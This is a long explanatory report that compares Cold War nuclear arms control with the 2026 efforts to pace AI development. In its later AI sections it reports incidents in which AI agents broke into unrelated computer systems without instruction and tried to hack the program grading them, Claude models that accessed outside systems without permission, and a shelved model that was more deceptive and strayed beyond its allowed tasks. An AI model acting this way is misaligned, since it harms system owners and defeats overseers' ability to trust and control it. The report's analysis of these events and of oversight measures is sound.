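The campaign did reduce fallout. In St. Louis, strontium-90 in milk reached its highest six-month average, 20 picocuries per gram of calcium, in early 1964, when debris from the tests of 1961 and 1962 was still coming down. By 1967 it had fallen to about 9. For the next four years it declined more slowly than it would have from radioactive decay alone, which Rosenthal took as a sign that fresh strontium was still arriving. France and China had not signed the treaty and were still testing in the atmosphere.

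Nuclear testing continued underground. These totals are based on the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which counts joint British-American tests as British.

| Years | American tests | Soviet tests | Average per year, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 85 | 33 | 10 |
| 1957–1962 | 215 | 188 | 67 |
| 1963–1992 | 730 | 494 | 41 |

The two superpowers tested less often after 1962 than in the preceding rush, but they carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain their development of nuclear weapons. That may be slightly too strong, because neither country could test a 50-megaton bomb underground. But by 1963 the American military was losing interest in very large warheads as it turned from threatening cities to targeting Soviet weapons.

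### Who deserves the credit?

Pauling won the Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign, but historians disagree about how much he and other scientists contributed to the 1963 treaty. Lawrence Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* gives most of the credit to worldwide public protest. His best evidence is what American leaders said in private. In a version of the essay on OpEdNews, he quotes Eisenhower telling nuclear weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the political losses from more testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". These men had no reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence to each other, so the quotations are strong evidence that protest influenced the 1958 moratorium. They are weaker evidence about the 1963 treaty, which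 came after the governments had resumed testing despite the protests.

Mian and colleagues give scientists a supporting role. In their account, the public already wanted an end to fallout, and Pauling and thousands of other scientists supplied the technical case. The tooth survey fits this account, because it gave worried parents numbers to show politicians.

Public protest cannot explain Soviet policy in the same way, because Soviet citizens could not organise against their government. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista looks instead at contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, especially through Pugwash. His 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, which Abrams (2001) reviews favourably, draws on Russian archives and interviews. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, a later lecture (Evangelista, 2023), quotes a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that credited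 Pugwash proposals with helping to produce the test ban and five other treaties.

That report came from a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, who had an interest in showing that the conferences were useful. The black boxes are stronger evidence, because the Soviet government adopted the scientists' proposal within months. But they were meant for a ban on underground tests, which negotiators failed to agree on, and the 1963 treaty did not use them. Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 he urged the minister in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons to revive the idea of a partial ban, and that the minister promised to raise it with Khrushchev. Sakharov did not know whether his suggestion had mattered. Evangelista himself lists other reasons for Soviet restraint, including the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War.

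Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, emphasises ideas that experts shared. Around 1960 a small group of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control, which held that rivals who would not disarm could still make each other safer through limited agreements. Several of them met in a seminar run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Kennedy became president, he made two of its participants his advisers, McGeorge Bundy on national security and Jerome Wiesner on science. Adler traces the group's ideas from the experts' writings into government and then to Moscow. His main case is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He explains that treaty better than the test ban, since Nehru had called for a halt to testing in 1954, before this group existed.

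The historian Paul Rubinson argues that the American government did more to contain the scientists than they did to restrain it. It made life difficult for those who condemned nuclear weapons on moral grounds. The State Department denied Pauling a passport in the early 1950s, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had collected signatures for him. The Danish physics journal KVANT (2024) contrasts Pauling with sceptics who worked inside the government. These insiders kept their influence by arguing in technical terms and accepting that the country would keep its weapons. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* views them more favourably and treats the 1963 treaty as the high point of their efforts to secure arms control. Rubinson's account better explains why the treaty left out underground tests. Bethe and his colleagues helped to get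 a ban, but the Joint Chiefs made sure that it came with more underground testing.

Others think state interests alone explain the treaty. By 1963 both superpowers had finished their largest test series and could continue underground. Both also wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. The historian Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. This view rests on the timing and terms of the treaty, under which the superpowers gave up little that they still needed. It does not explain why Eisenhower stopped testing in 1958 when his generals wanted to continue, or why underground testing was an option by 1963. Gerald Johnson, who ran nuclear tests for the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that his colleagues had developed underground testing because of growing concern about fallout.

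## What brought the intensity of the race down?

The arms race slowed at different times by different measures. The risk of war between the superpowers was probably highest in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Testing also peaked that year. After the test ban of 1963, it continued underground at a lower rate until the last Soviet test in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. The number of warheads, however, kept rising for almost a quarter of a century after 1962.

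| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 28,862 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 37,268 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 37,651 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 46,574 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 54,166 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 | 62,565 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 | 58,392 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 8,100 |

The American figures up to 1990 come from the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), which puts the American peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet figures are outside estimates. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) supplies the figures for 2026 and dates the world peak to 1986, at about 70,300 warheads. That total would imply roughly 45,000 Soviet warheads that year, though some estimates are thousands lower.

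The fall in the American total after 1967 is misleading, because the United States was adding strategic warheads, the ones that could reach Soviet cities. Historical Statistics of the United States, whose totals differ slightly from the official ones, lists 9,587 strategic warheads in 1967 and 14,320 in 1977. Over the same period all other warheads fell by half, from about 20,900 to 10,400, as the United States retired weapons for the battlefield, the sea and air defence.

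Nobody can measure the risk of war directly, and it did not decline steadily after 1962. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024), a post by a group that campaigns for limits on AI, lists two later scares. In 1983 a NATO exercise led Soviet leaders to fear an attack, though historians still disagree about how alarmed they were. In 1995 Russian leaders briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an attack.

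### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. He also had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and shorter-range missiles in Cuba would help make up for that. Kennedy's military chiefs favoured air strikes and an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade.

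On October 27 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons during the crisis, which they could have used against an invasion.

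During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Khrushchev broadcast his final decision on Moscow radio partly because that was quicker. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which began working at the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages left less room for mistakes in translation. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, to assure each other that their forces were not about to join in.

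The timing suggests that the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments into being more careful. They agreed to the hotline and the test ban within ten months, after years of fruitless talks about testing. No later confrontation brought them so close to war. A hotline can correct a misunderstanding, but it cannot settle a real conflict of interests or give either side a reason to build fewer weapons.

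Fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis did not make either government stop building nuclear weapons, and the crisis may even have encouraged the Soviet build-up. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By Norris and Cochran's estimates, Soviet strategic warheads increased from 497 at the end of 1962 to 2,550 ten years later. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because the Soviet Union was already developing better missiles.

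### Why more warheads bought less

A country that can retaliate after a surprise attack has less reason to strike first in a crisis and less need to match every new weapon its rival builds. Submarines gave the United States this second-strike capability. In 1967 they carried 1,630 warheads. Norris and Cochran report that about 60 percent of the submarines were normally at sea, so nearly 1,000 warheads would have survived an attack that destroyed every base on land.

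Extra warheads could add little to that threat. Pentagon analysts under Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, calculated that 400 one-megaton explosions would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 percent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to 39 percent and the industrial damage to only 77 percent. McNamara used this reasoning against generals who wanted more missiles. By 1967 the United States had stopped adding long-range missile launchers, five years before any agreement required it to.

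Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that nuclear strategy changed because much of the American advantage disappeared from the early 1960s. The United States still had almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, but this numerical advantage was becoming less useful because even a much smaller Soviet force might destroy several American cities.

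But second-strike capability did not stop the growth in warheads. In the 1970s both countries fitted missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each hit a different target. The American Minuteman III carried up to three, and a later version of the Soviet SS-18 up to ten. American submarine warheads rose from 1,630 in 1970 to 5,712 in 1978.

MIRVs also brought back some of the fear of a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, the attacker uses all 100 to destroy 50, and is left with none while the victim still has 50. If each missile has ten warheads, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 silos. Submarines at sea remained safe, but planners worried about their land-based missiles.

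The number of warheads the military wanted also depended on its targets. A planner who wants to be able to destroy cities soon has enough, but one who wants to destroy the enemy's missiles needs more whenever the enemy builds another silo. American and Soviet planners never stopped targeting each other's missiles, so the arithmetic that persuaded McNamara did not limit them for long.

### Parity, satellites and the agreements of 1972

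Rough parity made it easier to agree on limits. A freeze in 1962 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, so it had little reason to accept one. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on strategic weapons in early 1967. The Soviet government agreed in 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the start until November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. This rough equality in missiles was apparently enough for an agreement, even though the Soviet Union still had far fewer strategic warheads in mid-1972 (2,500 against 5,700, according to Defense Department figures that Norris and Cochran reproduce).

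Satellites removed the obstacle that had blocked agreements since 1946, the dispute over inspectors on Soviet territory. From the 1960s they let each country photograph the other's missile silos, bomber bases and submarine yards. The agreements of 1972 let each side check the other with its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, and forbade both sides from interfering with those means or deliberately hiding weapons from them.

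The main advantage of verification by satellite was that it required little trust between the superpowers, though it may also have built trust, as ControlAI argues. Satellites could count silos, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile or find bombs in a storehouse. The negotiators therefore set limits mostly on things that satellites could see.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it did not limit |
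|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | The arsenals of the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites with 100 interceptors each | Offensive weapons |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | Warheads per missile, bombers, shorter-range weapons, stored warheads |
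| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft; the warheads themselves |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Short-range and stored warheads |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Short-range and stored warheads |

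The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, ended with the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement. By limiting missile defences, the ABM Treaty removed a reason to build more weapons. A country that struck first would face only the weapons its rival had left, and even a modest defence might stop many of those. A rival that feared this would build more missiles to get through. The United States had developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

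The Interim Agreement did much less, because it roughly froze the number of launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile, which they did. Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,550 in 1972 to 11,540 in 1989. The superpowers signed a second SALT treaty in 1979 that would also have capped bombers and limited the number of missiles with MIRVs. The Senate never approved it, though both governments broadly observed its limits until 1986. ControlAI credits SALT with slowing the race, but the warhead counts show no slowdown. SALT may have prevented even faster growth, and it certainly made the growth easier to predict.

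### Other countries and the cost

Both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. A new nuclear power could start a war that drew them in, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China did in 1964. In 1963 Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections of their fissile material. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race. The treaty did not limit the number of weapons the nuclear powers could keep or set a deadline for reducing them.

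Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty only partly explains why so few countries built a bomb, since many had other reasons not to, including the protection of a superpower. The treaty also had some influence on the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson announced their agreement to hold talks on strategic arms on the day the treaty opened for signature. But their combined arsenals grew by more than half between 1970 and 1985.

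Restraint that resulted from cost alone is harder to find. A Brookings study put American spending on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Less than a tenth of this went on making warheads. Most of it paid for the missiles, aircraft and submarines to carry them and the people to operate them. Limiting launchers therefore saved more money than limiting warheads, and a government that wanted more warheads could add them to its missiles relatively cheaply. Cost was also a good argument for the ABM Treaty, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

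The Soviet Union had a smaller economy than the United States and spent a much larger share of it on its forces. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and more on reviving the economy. But his predecessors had more than tripled the stockpile after 1970, while economic growth was slowing. They could afford the weapons as long as they were willing to neglect other things. Cost also does not seem to be restraining governments now. The Turkish news report *Trump, Şi ve Putin'in nükleer diyalog deklarasyonu başlık sayılarını gündeme taşıdı* cites a campaign group's estimate that the nine nuclear powers spent a record $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025.

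### The deep cuts

In the INF Treaty of December 1987, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev also accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The inspectors could check things that satellites could not. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

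Most of the reductions came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union broke up. The American stockpile fell by half, from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in 1994. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of arms control agreements for the reductions. Because of this timing, Kristensen and colleagues object to officials who credit current or recent agreements.

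The dates suggest that the change in politics mattered more than the treaties. START I took effect only in December 1994, by which time the American stockpile had halved. The stockpile fell most in the year to September 1992, by 5,300 warheads. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded in October with similar measures. No treaty required either step. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads. But START I set binding limits on long-range forces and let each side inspect the other's, which made the reductions harder to reverse.

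### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently did not respond before the treaty expired. That day he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

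No treaty has replaced New START. On November 19 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way negotiations on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. It has about 620 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000, including retired ones. But China's total has more than doubled since 2013, when it was estimated at roughly 250.

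Some Cold War arrangements survive. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, and both run centres that exchange messages around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recounts that on September 11, 2001, officials used these centres to reassure the Kremlin that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. It also suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might agree, since it is unlikely to exceed that number, but the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

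The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, including retired ones. That total has fallen for decades because the United States and Russia have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the decline to reverse in the coming years. The number of warheads available for use is already growing, and rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

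### Which causes were necessary?

The 1972 limits probably could not have happened without second-strike capability and satellites. A government that feared a disarming attack could hardly accept a ceiling on its missiles, and without satellites to verify compliance, the superpowers would still have been arguing about inspectors. Rough parity in missiles was probably necessary too, because the Soviet Union would not have agreed to remain far behind. The Cuban missile crisis made both governments more cautious, but there is little reason to think the 1972 agreements depended on it. Their shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb helped bring them into negotiations, and the cost of missile defences strengthened the case for limiting them.

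These causes alone were not enough to reduce the arsenals. All of them were present by 1972, but the world's stockpile grew for another 14 years. The deep cuts also required a Soviet leader who no longer thought competing with the United States was worthwhile, and then the end of the contest. As relations between Washington and Moscow have become hostile again, the reductions have slowed and the treaties have lapsed, even though both countries still have satellites and submarines.

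The hotline came 14 years after the first Soviet test in 1949, and the first limits on strategic weapons came almost 23 years after it. The world's stockpile did not start falling until 37 years after the test. The absence of a nuclear war does not show that the danger in those years was small. If the chance of war was 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 23 years was about 79 percent. If the chance of war was 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it was about even. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war during the missile crisis alone at between one in three and even.

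## What have AI researchers' warnings changed so far?

AI researchers began warning the public about a race in 2023. It is hard to find a model from the next three years that was released later because of their warnings. Since the summer of 2026, companies have let in outside examiners, shelved a model and postponed a training run, but each company acted on its own. No two companies have agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has set a limit.

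### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

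In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Signing was easy because the statement didn't commit them to any action.

Governments responded in 2023. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Researchers' warnings probably helped prompt these steps, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

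In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, and no country adopted the ban.

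In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that researchers would have had nothing useful to study, because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about research, but a pause would also have given governments time to work out how to check on AI companies. His own employees were still asking for the tools to do that three years later.

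### The summer of 2026

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,171 signatories shortly after publication. They wanted Washington to back work with other countries on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

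The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the systems' capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They said people might need to gain time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

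That same summer, they got a concrete case to point to. In what people in the industry call the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being told to. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Other companies had similar but milder incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission during testing, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

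On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months there, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

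Coxon's evidence was narrower than his headline claim. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners later. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to be first. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had by then dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models, which gives his prediction some support.

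Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, and Coxon was not one of them. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was his fear that agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over much of the internet's computers within six to twelve months, though that timeframe is a guess.

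He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models of its time, would take in embedded evaluators, outside examiners with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
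3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, spent on making models safe, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

Altman endorsed Amodei in a post, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman also supported giving evaluators access. Hassabis had already spoken publicly in favour of being able to slow down, as a Google researcher pointed out when she signed the July statement. Musk, who had wanted a pause in 2023, signed a White House accord on AI safety at the end of September. By the autumn, the heads of four leading companies had publicly supported more caution, though only Amodei had set out what his own company would do.

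### What Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers for AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement with few details.

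The same week, Trump ruled out slowing down, telling reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that a country in the lead has no reason to open up its work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt to nuclear testing in 1954 on much the same grounds.

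On September 29 Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

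The accord created no legal duties and set no limit on speed. The outside auditor resembles a weaker form of Amodei's first step, because an auditor need not have an employee's access. It is unclear how much the researchers influenced the accord. Rugaber and his colleagues describe the meeting as a response to Americans' fears about AI. One clause, on models that break into other people's systems, came after companies had disclosed such break-ins. The incidents and public opinion may have mattered more than the July statement, although researchers had helped explain to the public what the incidents meant.

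Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the main result was an agreement that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, which Bessent announced afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi also said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cited Chinese state media.

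TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The agreement covers how militaries use AI, but not how fast it is developed. Reports from Shenzhen gave no sign that the incident channel was working yet. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel could clear up a misunderstanding without slowing either side down.

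Competition over chips continued around the time of the meeting. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing objected. The Chinese summary of the talks did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The day after the meeting Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI, but Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) also quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins."

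Congress has discussed stronger measures but passed none of them. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two other bills in June to protect human judgment in warfare.

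### What the companies changed

The clearest change is that outside evaluators now have more access to AI companies. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, received employee-like access in October. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

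METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, and METR said the public version lacked some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk. The public still learned from outsiders who had seen the evidence that an AI company was speeding up, but no rule required Anthropic to do anything about it.

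On September 28 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. In September OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time so that it could improve safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after customers had expected a new model. A company might well shelve a deceptive product without any open letter. The pause in training is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because it delayed models that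 nobody outside the company was waiting for.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January while it improved its security and alignment work, Amodei said in a second essay on November 30. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January. He argued that six weeks was "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also quotes him calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

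By Amodei's figures, a six-week delay is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China. But the delay is small compared with the speed METR measured. If Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks of a year and worked at twice the old rate for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic has postponed only one stage of one model.

Outsiders also have to take the delay on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company had told investors in October, when it filed to sell shares, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. The blogger concedes that this makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates,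 which would be much better than asking people to trust a company that had just gone public.

Anthropic adopted one rule aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, which a qualified agency could extend, and compares it to a control rod in a reactor (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). A wait limits how often each new model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The 14-day rule has little effect at present because no company trains a new generation every fortnight. It would start to limit the pace of development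 only if AI sped up research a great deal more.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. One founder of an AI company objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposal but complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example. The three bills Amodei backs by name are meant to restrain China.

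### What would a limit measure?

Companies that want a common limit have to agree on what to measure. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. For N tokens, the calculation is:

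log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower number means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to about 45 percent. Over the same period, the models went from holding a fluent conversation to transforming mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which number, so the measure is a poor way to decide where a safe limit lies, though it works well for comparing companies.

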